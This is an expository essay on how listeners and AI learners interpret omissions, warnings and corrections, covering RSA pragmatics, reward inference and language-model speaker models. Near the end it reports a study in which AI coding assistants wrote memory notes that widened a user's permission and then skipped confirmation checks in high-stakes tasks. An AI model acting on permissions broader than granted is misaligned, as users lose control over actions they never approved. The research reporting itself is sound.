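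The second study is closer to a missing warning, and the model did worse on it. Someone asked Keith whether his colleague Carl had done something wrong at work, and Keith said nothing. If Keith was Carl's enemy, his silence should suggest that Carl was innocent, since an enemy would be glad to report him. Participants did think Carl was less likely to be guilty when Keith was his enemy than when Keith was his friend. But the effect was stronger when Keith rarely saw Carl and when the question came at a party, whereas it should have been strongest when they worked together every day and Keith was asked at an official enquiry. A programming error also lost almost half of the data, though apparently at random. Young and colleagues suggest that people expected Keith to hold back for fear of getting a colleague into trouble, but they had not found a version of the model that produced the results.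 A guide might stay silent for a similar reason, such as not wanting to embarrass whoever is responsible for the rotten plank.

### Sellers who keep quiet

Economists have studied silence from people who profit from making a good impression. Suppose an inspector grades private footpaths for safety from 1 to 5, each grade is equally common, and the owners charge for entry. An owner can post the grade for free or post nothing, but can't post a false grade. Walkers pay more for a path they believe is safer.

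If walkers assume that a blank board means an average path, they will treat it as a 3, so owners with a 4 or 5 will post their grades. Once they do, a blank board means a grade of 3 or less, with an average of 2, so owners with a 3 gain by posting too. That lowers the average behind a blank board to 1.5, so owners with a 2 post theirs. In the end, only the owners of the worst paths have no reason to post, and walkers who understand this treat every blank board as a 1. The theory therefore predicts that owners will disclose nearly all the information without a law requiring it.

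In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this prediction with a simple laboratory game between informed senders and uninformed receivers. The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback on the results of their guesses. The receivers' actions matched the beliefs they reported, so their mistake was in what they inferred from silence, not in how they acted on it. The senders' expectations about the receivers were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trust tended to withhold more.

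In RSA terms, a walker who reads a blank board as a 3 is a literal listener, who rules nothing out because of silence. A pragmatic listener one layer up would realise that owners with a 1 or 2, and perhaps some with a 3, have left their boards blank, and would guess between 1.5 and 2. Reaching a guess of 1 takes several more rounds of reasoning, and people find such deep reasoning difficult even in simple word games.

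If a walker reads too little into silence about a hazard, he will be more careful than he needs to be with a good guide, but not careful enough with a path owner.

### When the model takes an omission as confirmation

So far, leaving out a hazard has never made the walker think it more likely, but it can in the standard RSA model, where the speaker cares only about the listener's beliefs.

Suppose the walker asks what is on the path. He knows about the wasps, and because it is July he thinks there is a 0.9 chance of nettles as well. The guide can say "wasps" at a cost of 0, "wasps and nettles" at 0.5, or "wasps but no nettles" at 1, and β is 3. If there are nettles, "wasps" alone already leaves him 90 percent sure of the truth, so she avoids the cost of the longer answer and says it with probability 0.77. If there are none, "wasps" would badly mislead him, so she says it with probability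 only 0.02. Hearing "wasps" should therefore raise his probability of nettles from 0.90 to 0.997. If he had started at 0.50, the same answer would have lowered his probability to 0.33.

Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, work out when this happens. Linguists call the usual interpretation, in which "wasps" means only wasps, exhaustive, so they call the reverse anti-exhaustive. In the nettle example, it occurs when

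ln [P(nettles) / P(no nettles)] > C("wasps but no nettles") − C("wasps and nettles")

The right-hand side is 0.5 here, so the switch comes when the walker's starting probability passes 0.62. Making the guide more rational by raising β doesn't change this threshold, because β does not appear in the condition.

To see whether people reason like this, Cremers and colleagues told online participants about Alex, who could buy a sandwich alone or add soup at a discount. The discount varied, which changed how likely she seemed to buy soup. Participants first marked on a slider how likely she was to buy it. One group then learned that Alex had answered "The sandwich" or "The sandwich and the soup" when someone asked about her order, and judged how likely she was to have bought soup. A second group learned what she had bought and typed what she would say.

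Only 15 of the 147 people who read "The sandwich" thought soup more likely afterwards than before. These answers were most common when soup had seemed unlikely at the start, which is the reverse of the model's prediction and looks like random error. In the other group, all 72 people who learned that Alex had bought both the sandwich and soup mentioned both. As the model predicted, though, people who had expected soup were somewhat more likely to write something like "just the sandwich" when Alex hadn't bought any.

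However, the listeners' inferences did not match the speakers' behavior. Every speaker mentioned the soup when Alex had bought it, so a listener who understood this would have concluded from "The sandwich" that there was almost certainly no soup. But listeners who had expected soup still thought it fairly likely. Like the receivers in the disclosure game, they inferred too little from the omission.

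Cremers and colleagues then fitted nine versions of RSA to both groups' answers. They scored each with the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower scores are better. The table below shows the scores for five of the nine. In the last column, the two longer messages must have the same cost, which is reasonable because participants' versions of them were almost exactly the same length.

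| Model | Score with any costs | Score with equal costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervaluationist | 492 | 514 |
| Wonky world | 492 | 591 |
| Lexical intentions | 551 | 555 |
| Lexical uncertainty, with an "only" reading | 593 | 591 |
| Standard RSA | 659 | 674 |

In the wonky world model, which Degen and colleagues proposed in 2015, the listener may decide that the speaker doesn't share the usual expectations. If Alex says only "the sandwich" when everyone would expect soup, perhaps she doesn't know that people expect it. The best fit required listeners to start with a 0.86 probability that the usual expectations didn't apply, which is odd because they had just reported those expectations on a slider. The model also fitted well only if "the sandwich and the soup" took no extra effort to say.

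In the other three alternatives, grammar allows "the sandwich" to mean "only the sandwich". In the supervaluationist model, the speaker doesn't know which meaning the listener will choose, so if the whole order matters, she avoids any answer that would be false on either one. If Alex also bought soup, the speaker can't just say "the sandwich" unless the soup is irrelevant. A listener who hears only "the sandwich" can conclude that there was no soup or that it wasn't relevant. This suits warnings well, since a walker who hears only about wasps can likewise conclude that there are no nettles or that they aren't worth mentioning.

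A hidden "only" can't explain what complete silence implies, though, because there is no sentence to contain it. Silence should sometimes confirm what the listener already expects. Suppose the nest has been by the gate all summer, and the walker is 90 percent sure that it is still there and plans a detour. If it has gone, telling him would be worth 2 units, because he could skip the detour. If it is still there, a warning would be worth only 0.1, because he is already being careful. With the other numbers as on the clear day, the guide's silence should raise his probability that the nest is there from 0.90 to 0.98. The sandwich experiment doesn't count against this inference, because Alex was answering a direct question about her whole order, whereas the guide is only deciding whether anything needs saying.

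### What a learner should make of omissions

Anyone building a machine that learns from ordinary speech has to decide how it should treat what the speaker leaves out. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied this in a game where one player had eight seconds to steer a robot around a field and collect coloured shapes. The other player, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth and sent advice after each round. After recording 104 pairs of people, the researchers built three artificial learners and paired them with new human teachers.

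The literal learner scores the tone of each message from −30 to 30, works out which features the message is about, and adjusts its estimate of what those features are worth. The pragmatic learner does the same, except that it treats a message with no obvious tone, such as "pink circles", as positive. After every message, it also adjusts its estimates for all the features that the teacher didn't mention, as if she had criticised them with a tone of −30.

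| Learner | Percentage of the best possible score, with live teachers | Percentage when learning only from descriptions in the recorded games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Neural network trained on the recorded games | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 58.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic learner came close to human performance, even though the human learners could also see their scores. Sumers and colleagues did not test the pragmatic learner's two additions separately, so part of the gain may come from the assumption about tone. They also chose the value −30 by trying different settings, and it may not suit other tasks.

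Assuming that unmentioned features are bad would not work for warnings. Teachers in this game rarely described features as bad, so a feature they left out was often one to avoid. But if a teacher says "yellow is bad", a learner using this rule also lowers its estimate of pink and blue, when it should infer that they are probably better than yellow. Similarly, a walker warned only about wasps would become more afraid of a footbridge that the speaker didn't mention.

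*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) treats the features that people leave out as irrelevant to their preferences rather than bad. It creates extra training examples by changing those features in the options that someone has compared. Assuming that omitted features are irrelevant would be reasonable for a walker whose guide knows the path well, but not for the robot in inverse reward design, whose designer left out lava because she never thought of it. A single rule for omissions will go wrong with any teacher who sometimes recommends and sometimes warns, because the learner first has to work out which she is doing.

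## What if the listener misjudges the speaker's aim?

A listener also has to judge how broadly the speaker means a remark to apply. Suppose the walker bends down to pick a blue mushroom and the guide says "not that one". She may mean only that this mushroom is a bad choice, or she may want him never to eat blue ones. He may avoid good mushrooms for years if he mistakes a passing remark for a general rule, or eat a bad one tomorrow if he misses a rule she intended.

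Sumers and colleagues represent the speaker's aim with a horizon, the number of the listener's future choices that the speaker has in mind. They developed the idea through simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, then tested it on people in *How to talk so AI will learn*.

### How the horizon changes what a speaker says

Both papers turn the game of colors and shapes into mushroom picking. A mushroom's reward is again the sum of the values of its features:

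R(a, w) = w · φ(a)

Here φ(a) records which features mushroom a has, and w lists what each feature is worth. The colors keep their old values (green 2, red 0, blue −2), and spots (1), solid caps (0) and stripes (−1) replace the shapes. Each of the 84 possible patches contains three different mushrooms.

The speaker can send one message, either an instruction or a description. A literal listener follows an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", in any patch that has that mushroom and picks at random in the others. Given a description, such as "blue is worth −2", he adopts that value, keeps his other beliefs, and chooses by softmax.

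Each message has a present utility, which is the listener's average reward in the patch in front of him, and a future utility, which is his average reward over all the patches he might visit later. The horizon H sets the balance between them:

U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u)

With a horizon of 1, only the patch in sight counts. With a horizon of 4, it counts for a quarter of the total.

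Suppose the visible patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a solid red one worth 0 and a solid blue one worth −2. The table compares four true messages.

| Message | Present utility | Future utility | Total, horizon 1 | Total, horizon 2 | Total, horizon 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
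| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The instruction is best for this patch because it leaves the listener nothing to work out. But only a third of patches have a spotted red mushroom, and in the others he is back to guessing. With a horizon of 2, the best true message is the one about blue, which helps a little here and a lot elsewhere. With a horizon of 4, it is the one about green, although there is nothing green in sight. (If the speaker may exaggerate, "spots are worth 2" does best at a horizon of 2, but people rarely say such things.)

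Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated speakers in all 84 patches. Speakers who could use both kinds of message gave only descriptions once the horizon exceeded 2. Larger patches favour instructions, because a description of one feature often can't identify the best of many mushrooms.

The model doesn't include "not that one", because each of its instructions names something to take. If the phrase makes the walker avoid solid blue mushrooms and choose at random among the rest, he earns 0.50 in this patch and 0.25 in later ones. With "Blue is worth −2", he earns the same in this patch but 0.96 in later ones. A guide who is thinking ahead at all should therefore name the color, unless that takes more effort or color isn't the problem. So when the walker hears only "not that one", he has some reason to think that she means just this mushroom.

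### Inferring how far ahead the speaker is looking

A pragmatic listener who has the speaker's horizon wrong can end up worse off than if he had taken her literally.

Suppose that, in the patch above, the guide says "take the spotted red one". The walker knows every value except those of red and green. He remembers that one is worth 2 and the other 0, but not which is which, and he thinks the two possibilities equally likely. In fact, green is worth 2. For simplicity, the guide can give only instructions, and β is 3. The next patch has one solid red mushroom and one solid green one.

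| How the walker interprets the instruction | Probability he gives to red being the good color | Average reward in the next patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literally | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Thinks horizons of 1 and 4 equally likely beforehand | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

With a horizon of 1, the guide would probably recommend the spotted red mushroom, because it is the best one in this patch whichever color is better. The walker therefore learns almost nothing about red from her advice. With a horizon of 4, a guide who knew that green was better would often have told him to take spotted green mushrooms, the best kind, even though there were none here. A walker who assumes a horizon of 4 takes her silence about green as a sign that red is better, and passes over the green mushroom in the next patch.

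The third walker treats the horizon as one more thing to infer. He considers each possible horizon and adds up the results:

L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

The instruction raises the listener's probability for a horizon of 1 from 0.50 to 0.66, because a guide thinking ahead would have spread her choices over more mushrooms. This limits how much he reads into it. He still does worse than the literal listener in this example, which has an unusually misleading patch, but inference helps on average. In the simulations, Sumers and colleagues gave the speaker a horizon of 1 and let the listener assume anything from 1 to 10. Listeners who assumed too long a horizon earned less than literal ones. A listener who started with equal probabilities for six horizons drew more cautious conclusions and avoided this loss.

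The same mistake can arise when a robot learns by watching someone. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for her to consider. A robot that assumes she has weighed up both will conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. In tests with several kinds of irrational behaviour, using the wrong model of the person harmed learning far more than the irrationality did.

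### Ninety-nine mushroom guides

In their experiment with tourists, Sumers and colleagues kept the 99 of 119 participants who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists, giving 2,772 messages in all. Participants could see the patch where a tourist would start, and knew whether the tourist would then visit zero, one or three other patches, which the participants couldn't see. These itineraries correspond to horizons of 1, 2 and 4. Participants chose their messages from nine instructions and 16 descriptions.

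As the model predicts, participants preferred to give instructions to tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions to those visiting more. Their preference changed a lot between one patch and two, but the change between two and four only just reached statistical significance.

Sumers and colleagues then gave the messages to several artificial listeners and calculated the average reward each would earn across all possible patches. A listener that picks at random earns 0, and one with perfect knowledge earns 1.75. They also measured how much the advice helped a learner that could try mushrooms and see the rewards. The last column gives the learner's regret, the total reward it lost over 25 choices compared with always taking the best mushroom.

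| Listener | Average future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener who inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one who knew it, and the difference was statistically significant. Participants did not always tailor their advice to the itinerary, so their phrasing was a better guide than the itinerary to what they had in mind. On regret, the listener who knew the horizon did better, perhaps because the one who inferred it remained less certain about the rewards.

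Assuming a horizon of 1 and assuming a horizon of 4 both worked better than literal interpretation, so the failure in the simulations did not appear in these averages. This is weak reassurance, because the simulated failure involved speakers who were thinking of only one patch, and about two-thirds of the tourists had further patches to visit. That mix of tourists also helps explain why assuming 4 worked better than assuming 1.

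Pragmatic inference raised the average reward by 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. The model assumes that speakers are willing to exaggerate, so a pragmatic listener who hears "spots are worth 1" assigns some probability to other values. Participants nearly always told the truth, so this assumption was wrong. A listener who took descriptions literally and inferred the horizon only from instructions would have averaged a reward of about 0.98, more than any listener in the table.

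The gain on instructions partly reflects how little the literal listener learns from them. If told to take a spotted red mushroom, he learns nothing about spots or red. Following instructions literally also hurts him when he can learn from experience. In 57 percent of the instructions, participants named a mushroom other than the best kind overall, usually because the best kind wasn't in the patch. If told to take a solid green mushroom, the literal listener keeps doing so even after finding out that spotted green ones are better.

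### What the mushroom game leaves out

Participants could send only one message, so a tourist could not ask "do you mean all blue ones?" They chose the message from a menu, and everyone agreed on what each item meant. Real guides choose their own words, and a walker may not know which mushrooms count as blue.

The rewards matter more for warnings, because in this setup good and bad features are equally common and no mushroom is deadly. Suppose a white kind appears in one patch in a thousand, and eating it loses 10,000 units. A listener choosing at random among three mushrooms would eat it in a third of the patches where it grows. Warning him prevents an average loss of about 3.3 units per future patch, compared with the 1.28 he gains from learning that green is worth 2. A guide with a horizon of 4 would very probably warn him, but one with a horizon of 1 has no reason to mention white mushrooms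 unless one is in front of the listener.

If the second guide says "take the spotted red one" and the walker assumes that she is looking four patches ahead, he will conclude that there is almost certainly nothing deadly in the woods. But she was thinking only about this patch, so her silence is no evidence of that. Misjudging the horizon is therefore most dangerous with harms too rare to be in view when the speaker gives her advice.

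### Is the speaker teaching at all?

Even a guide with a horizon of 1 chooses her words to help the walker. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when a robot learns from someone who may not be trying to teach it.

In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person cross a park. If grass is allowed, someone who is simply going somewhere is equally likely to use either, while someone who wants to teach the robot would always choose the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. If the robot assumes that she is just walking, it lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. If it assumes that she is teaching, it lowers it to zero, which is right if she is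 teaching but badly overconfident if she isn't.

Milli and Dragan prove that this second kind of error is never the better one to make. Call the person a teacher or a doer, and call the robot pragmatic if it assumes she is teaching and literal if it assumes she is not. Write U for how well the person and the robot do together:

U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(doer, literal) ≥ U(doer, pragmatic)

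Each step follows from the definitions. The pragmatic robot responds optimally to a teacher, so no other robot does better with her. A teacher adapts her behaviour to help a literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a doer would. The literal robot responds optimally to a doer. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a doer.

The proof alone is not enough to decide which robot to build, because the choice also depends on how common teachers are and how large the gaps between the pairs are. If nearly everyone is teaching, a pragmatic robot may still do better on average.

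As evidence, Milli and Dragan reanalysed an experiment from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colors was either safe or took away 2 points when stepped on. Some participants played only for points. Others knew that a learner would watch them and then play on another grid, and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. These teachers behaved differently, for instance by visiting several safe colors or walking in loops over safe tiles.

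Milli and Dragan had both robots guess from each person's path which colors were safe. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with doers than the literal robot did with teachers. The literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with teachers. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is surprising because the pragmatic robot used a leading model of teaching, with settings that researchers had already fitted to this experiment.

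One explanation is that some of the people who were supposed to teach did little teaching. The teaching model described only 70 percent of the supposed teachers better than the ordinary model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in this simulation, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

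These participants gave demonstrations, which differ from speech. Someone crossing a park may not know that anyone is learning from her, while someone who says "not that one" is at least talking to the walker. A listener is therefore less likely to think someone is teaching when she is only going about her business. He is more likely to overestimate how carefully she chose her words, or how much she considered what she left out.

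### Would a better model of the speaker help?

Milli and Dragan tried to correct for such misjudgments by giving the robot a more accurate model of people. They let the pragmatic robot assume a mixture of teaching and ordinary behaviour, but it did no better. They also show that a model can predict what people do more accurately and still be worse for inferring what they want.

In a hazard version of their example, the guide makes nine remarks, three about minor hazards and six about serious ones. She says "it's fine" about two of the minor hazards and "careful" about the third. She says "careful" about two of the serious ones and "keep away" about the other four. A model with exactly these frequencies predicts her remarks best. But if the listener uses this model and starts by assuming that minor and serious hazards are equally common, he will conclude that "careful" is equally likely to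 mean either. A model that predicts her remarks less well, in which she says "careful" about two-thirds of serious hazards, leads him to conclude correctly that two in three of her "careful" remarks concern serious hazards.

The less accurate model of the speaker gives the listener the correct answer only because its error cancels out his mistaken belief about how common the hazards are. Serious hazards are twice as common as minor ones in this example, and if he knew that, the accurate model would also give him the correct answer. The example shows that correcting one part of the listener's reasoning can mislead him when another part is still wrong. It does not show that accurate models are harmful in themselves.

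In a later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion. They first prove that a tiny error in the model of a person can produce an enormous error in the inferred rewards. However, their proof places the errors on exactly the actions that the robot observes, which is unlikely in practice. They then prove that if the person's behaviour satisfies a condition called strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the rewards is at most 2/c times the average gap between the model and the person's real behaviour. The constant c measures how sharply the observed choices count against wrong reward values. Roughly, strong log-concavity requires behaviour to respond steadily to rewards, so that making chocolate more valuable never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to preferring vanilla.

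For warnings, c can be very small. In the example of the wasps' nest on the clear day, c is about 0.02 when the loss is near 10, where a small change in the loss would noticeably change how often the guide mentions the nest. When the loss is near 50, she mentions it almost every time, and c is below a millionth. The guarantee is then too weak to be useful, for the same reason that the walker could not tell a loss of 50 from a loss of 100.

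In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) said that people's behaviour probably doesn't satisfy the condition, "but almost". She concluded that better models of people will probably lead to better inferred rewards, and that without them we might get "catastrophically bad reward models".

Another reply is that pragmatic learning can work very well when the teacher really is teaching. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), a pragmatic learner paired with a teacher who avoided ambiguous demonstrations learned to reach all its goals twice as fast as a literal learner paired with an ordinary teacher. But the teachers were programs built to behave as the learner expected, so the result supports only the top of Milli and Dragan's ranking.

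A more direct solution is for the listener to infer the speaker's horizon instead of assuming one. This worked with real people, but Sumers and colleagues had told them to be helpful. Their listener also doesn't allow for a speaker who is thinking aloud or repeating a rule she doesn't understand. He could include these possibilities, but he would then learn less from each remark.

The listener would still need to know what else the speaker could have said. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In the worst case, the robot thinks the person chose the worst option and concludes that they want the opposite of what they actually want. Some of these errors do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure of the options can err in the safer direction.

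### Learning from corrections

Recent work on robots has concentrated on what a remark refers to. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a driver's words with a tug on the steering wheel. If the driver steers away from some traffic cones, the movement alone doesn't show whether they dislike cones, prefer the other lane or want to be nearer a puddle. Saying "Stay away from the cones!" makes it clear that the cones are the reason. A language model estimates which features the driver is talking about and how the values of those features should change, and assigns a confidence to that change. Vague words like "Stay away!" get less confidence, so the car relies more on the steering. *QuickLAP* cut the error in the learned rewards by more than 70 percent compared with learning from steering alone or combining the two in simpler ways.

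*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) also uses actions to clarify vague words. A person says "Stay away" while showing a robot arm how to deliver a mug of coffee, and a language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one to work out what the arm should stay away from. The method performed up to 15 percent better than earlier methods combining language with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

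Neither method infers the speaker's horizon, meaning how far into the future the speaker intends the instruction to apply. If the driver says "stay away from the cones" only because workers are standing among them today, QuickLAP treats this as a change in how much the driver minds cones in general.

AI assistants that keep notes between conversations often misjudge how long an instruction applies. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had assistants carry out minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an assistant asked for confirmation, the user said there was no need to keep asking. The assistant then wrote a note for future sessions. In a sample of 599 such notes, 93 percent gave broader permission than the user had. When users instead said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of 575 notes limited this to the task at hand.

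The researchers then gave the notes to the same models in new, simulated situations with much higher stakes, where the assistant should have checked before acting. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped this check less than 1 percent of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 percent of cases and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. Careless note-taking was only part of the problem, since the models still skipped the check in 10 to 60 percent of cases when they had the original conversation instead of a note.

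Every test situation lay outside what the user had meant, so an assistant that never generalised would have had a perfect score. Users also complain when assistants generalise too little. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that people had given to coding assistants and tested whether assistants would follow them in later tasks. With a standard memory system, the assistants still violated 57.5 percent of the preferences that applied.

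Their system works out whether a correction should last and where it applies, then turns it into a rule with conditions and exceptions. Where it can, it checks the assistant's work against the rule. In tests with simulated users, it had the lowest rate of violations for all three models on both benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark, the rate was 39 percent, compared with 82 percent for the best competing system. The checks also help, so judging the scope of a correction correctly may account for only part of the improvement.

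When the system can't tell how broadly a correction is meant to apply, it doesn't turn it into an active rule. That is a sensible default for permissions like "no need to check with me", which can do serious damage if interpreted too broadly. With a warning, it is often safer to make the rule active. If the walker is unsure whether "not that one" covers all blue mushrooms, avoiding them all may mean he misses a few good meals, but eating a poisonous one could kill him.

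## Can a language model stand in for the human speaker?

The mushroom guides picked their advice from a fixed menu of up to 30 messages. A hand-built speaker model needs such a list of alternatives, but people word real warnings freely. A guide might say "mind the gate" or "I'd go round if I were you", and nobody can list every possibility. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) describes the same limitation in RSA models of politeness, which mostly explain choices among a few fixed utterances.

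*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model as the speaker model. A language model predicts the next word of a text, so it implicitly gives a probability to every possible message, and nobody has to list the messages by hand. The listener is a program learning an unfamiliar video game with advice from an earlier player.

### From "avoid yellow" to "yellow kills"

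The games consist of coloured squares on a grid. The player controls a dark blue one and has to find out which squares are deadly, which ones move when pushed, and how to win. Colas and colleagues call a candidate set of rules a theory, T, and write each theory as a small program that the learner can run. After some experience of the game, E, and a message, L, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

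The starting probability P(T) favours theories with few rules. To find P(E | T), the learner replays its own moves 20 times in the candidate game and counts how often the events it saw happen again. P(L | T) is the speaker model. Colas and colleagues put the theory into words, ask the language model Llama 3.1 70B to write advice for a new player, and calculate how likely it would be to write exactly the message L. That is the product of the probabilities of its successive words:

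P(L | T) ≈ P(word 1 | T) × P(word 2 | T, word 1) × …

Suppose the message is "avoid yellow at all cost!" Any two kinds of object have a one-in-four chance of interacting, and the nine types of interaction are equally likely, so the prior probability that yellow kills the player is about 0.03. Suppose also that the language model would write this exact sentence one time in a billion if yellow kills and one time in a hundred billion if it doesn't. The first probability is a hundred times the second, so the message multiplies the odds that yellow kills by a hundred and raises the probability to 0.74.

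Now suppose the player dies while touching a yellow square and a red one at the same moment.

| | Probability that yellow kills, before the death | After the death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the message | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| With the message | 0.74 | 0.99 |

Without advice, the death leaves the learner unable to tell which square was responsible. With the advice, it is nearly certain that yellow kills.

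Even a small game has more than 10²⁰ possible theories, so the learner keeps only 20 at a time and tries changing one rule in each. To find promising changes faster, it also asks the language model multiple-choice questions about the message, such as what happens when the player touches yellow. The answers influence which rules the learner tries, and it then uses Bayes' rule to decide which to keep.

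### Ten games and 120 players

Colas and colleagues tested the learner and 120 people on ten games. Each person played five of them, with 15 lives to complete four levels. Forty people learned only from experience, 40 also read a message from an earlier human player, and 40 read a message written by the program. Everyone then wrote advice for a future player and earned a bonus equal to the one their reader won, which gave them a reason to make the advice useful.

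Of the messages people wrote, 88 percent described how objects behave, 74 percent described a way to lose and 64 percent described how to win. Eleven percent contained errors. With advice from a person, the median number of lives people needed fell from 4 to 2.25, and the median for the program fell from 2.5 to 1.25. Advice helped least in games that mostly required quick reactions.

In four of the games, people and programs who received a message warning of a danger died between 37 and 67 percent less often. The warnings may not explain the whole difference, since longer messages also helped more and a player who bothers to describe the dangers may give better advice in general.

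One message wrongly warned that green squares were dangerous. Neither the person nor the program that received it touched a green square in their first three attempts, while other players did so five times on average. This is only one message, but it shows why a false warning can last, since a player who avoids green never finds out that it is harmless.

### Do only relative likelihoods matter?

Colas and colleagues accept that a language model does not accurately model human speakers. They defend its use by arguing that the learner uses only relative likelihoods, meaning how much more probable a message is under one theory than under another.

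This works for errors of style. The language model might make "avoid yellow at all cost!" a thousand times too improbable because it prefers flat, complete sentences. If it does so under every theory, the factor of a thousand cancels and the learner's beliefs are unaffected. For two theories T₁ and T₂, the learner's odds are wrong by a factor of

[P_LM(L | T₁) / P_human(L | T₁)] ÷ [P_LM(L | T₂) / P_human(L | T₂)]

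where P_LM is the language model's probability for the message and P_human is the real one. The factor is 1 only if the language model misjudges the message equally under both theories.

A language model cannot stand in for the human speaker if it mentions some hazards more or less readily than people do. Suppose people mention 90 percent of deadly squares that chase the player but only 40 percent of those that stay still, while the model would mention 95 percent of both. Neither people nor the model ever call a harmless square deadly. The learner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular square is deadly, then reads a message that doesn't mention it.

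| Kind of square | Probability that it is deadly, using people's real habits | Using the language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chases the player | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Stays still | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The language model causes little error on the first square. On the second, it leads the learner to treat a serious possibility of danger as remote, because the learner mistakes an ordinary human omission for evidence of safety.

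Using a language model in place of the human speaker can also make the learner trust warnings too much. Suppose people warn about a deadly square 40 percent of the time and mistakenly warn about a harmless one 2 percent of the time. A warning should then raise the probability that a square is deadly from 0.03 to 0.36. If the language model would warn about a deadly square 95 percent of the time and a harmless one 0.1 percent of the time, the learner will raise that probability to 0.96 instead.

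In the real study, the language model probably gives more complete warnings than people do. Colas and colleagues instructed it to "List all killing and transformation interactions" and always to specify how to win and lose. About a quarter of the human messages described no way to lose. In the game *jaws*, one person wrote, "You will lose the game if you go over other color blocks." The model wrote that "orange, brown, and pink objects will kill you on contact", and added that the orange ones chase the player.

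The results also suggest that the language model simulates itself better than it simulates people. The table gives the gain from advice on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many levels a player completes with how quickly they complete them.

| Learner | Gain from human advice | Gain from the program's advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Program | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The program learned significantly more from messages written by the program than from messages written by people, while the difference for human learners could be due to chance. Better knowledge of the games doesn't explain the program's result, because even when the program wrote advice based on what human players had experienced, other copies learned more from it than from the messages people had written. Colas and colleagues point to communication style, since people used analogies such as "orange is like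 terminator" and often left out important things they had discovered.

The multiple-choice questions give the learner some protection because their instructions tell the language model to answer "I don't know" when the message doesn't settle the matter, so its answers aren't based on what the speaker left unsaid. The questions also contributed more than the speaker model did. Removing them reduced the program's performance by 0.058 on the same scale, and with the speaker model alone, the program was only 0.030 ahead of learning from experience.

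None of this tests whether a learner can infer how bad a harm is. Every deadly square takes one life, so the program only has to identify which squares are deadly. Even if severity varied, a speaker who lists every danger wouldn't help the learner infer it. When the walker hears about the wasps from a guide who can make only one remark, his probability for the larger loss rises from 0.50 to 0.82. If he thinks she would have mentioned them however mild the stings were, it stays at 0.50.

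A better stand-in would have to leave things out as people do. To test this, one could ask the language model for a single remark and compare how often it and real players mention each hazard. In a related test of politeness, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits an RSA model to a language model's answers to estimate how much weight they give to being informative and to sparing someone's feelings. Fitting an RSA model of warnings to both people's and a language model's remarks would show whether their weights are similar.

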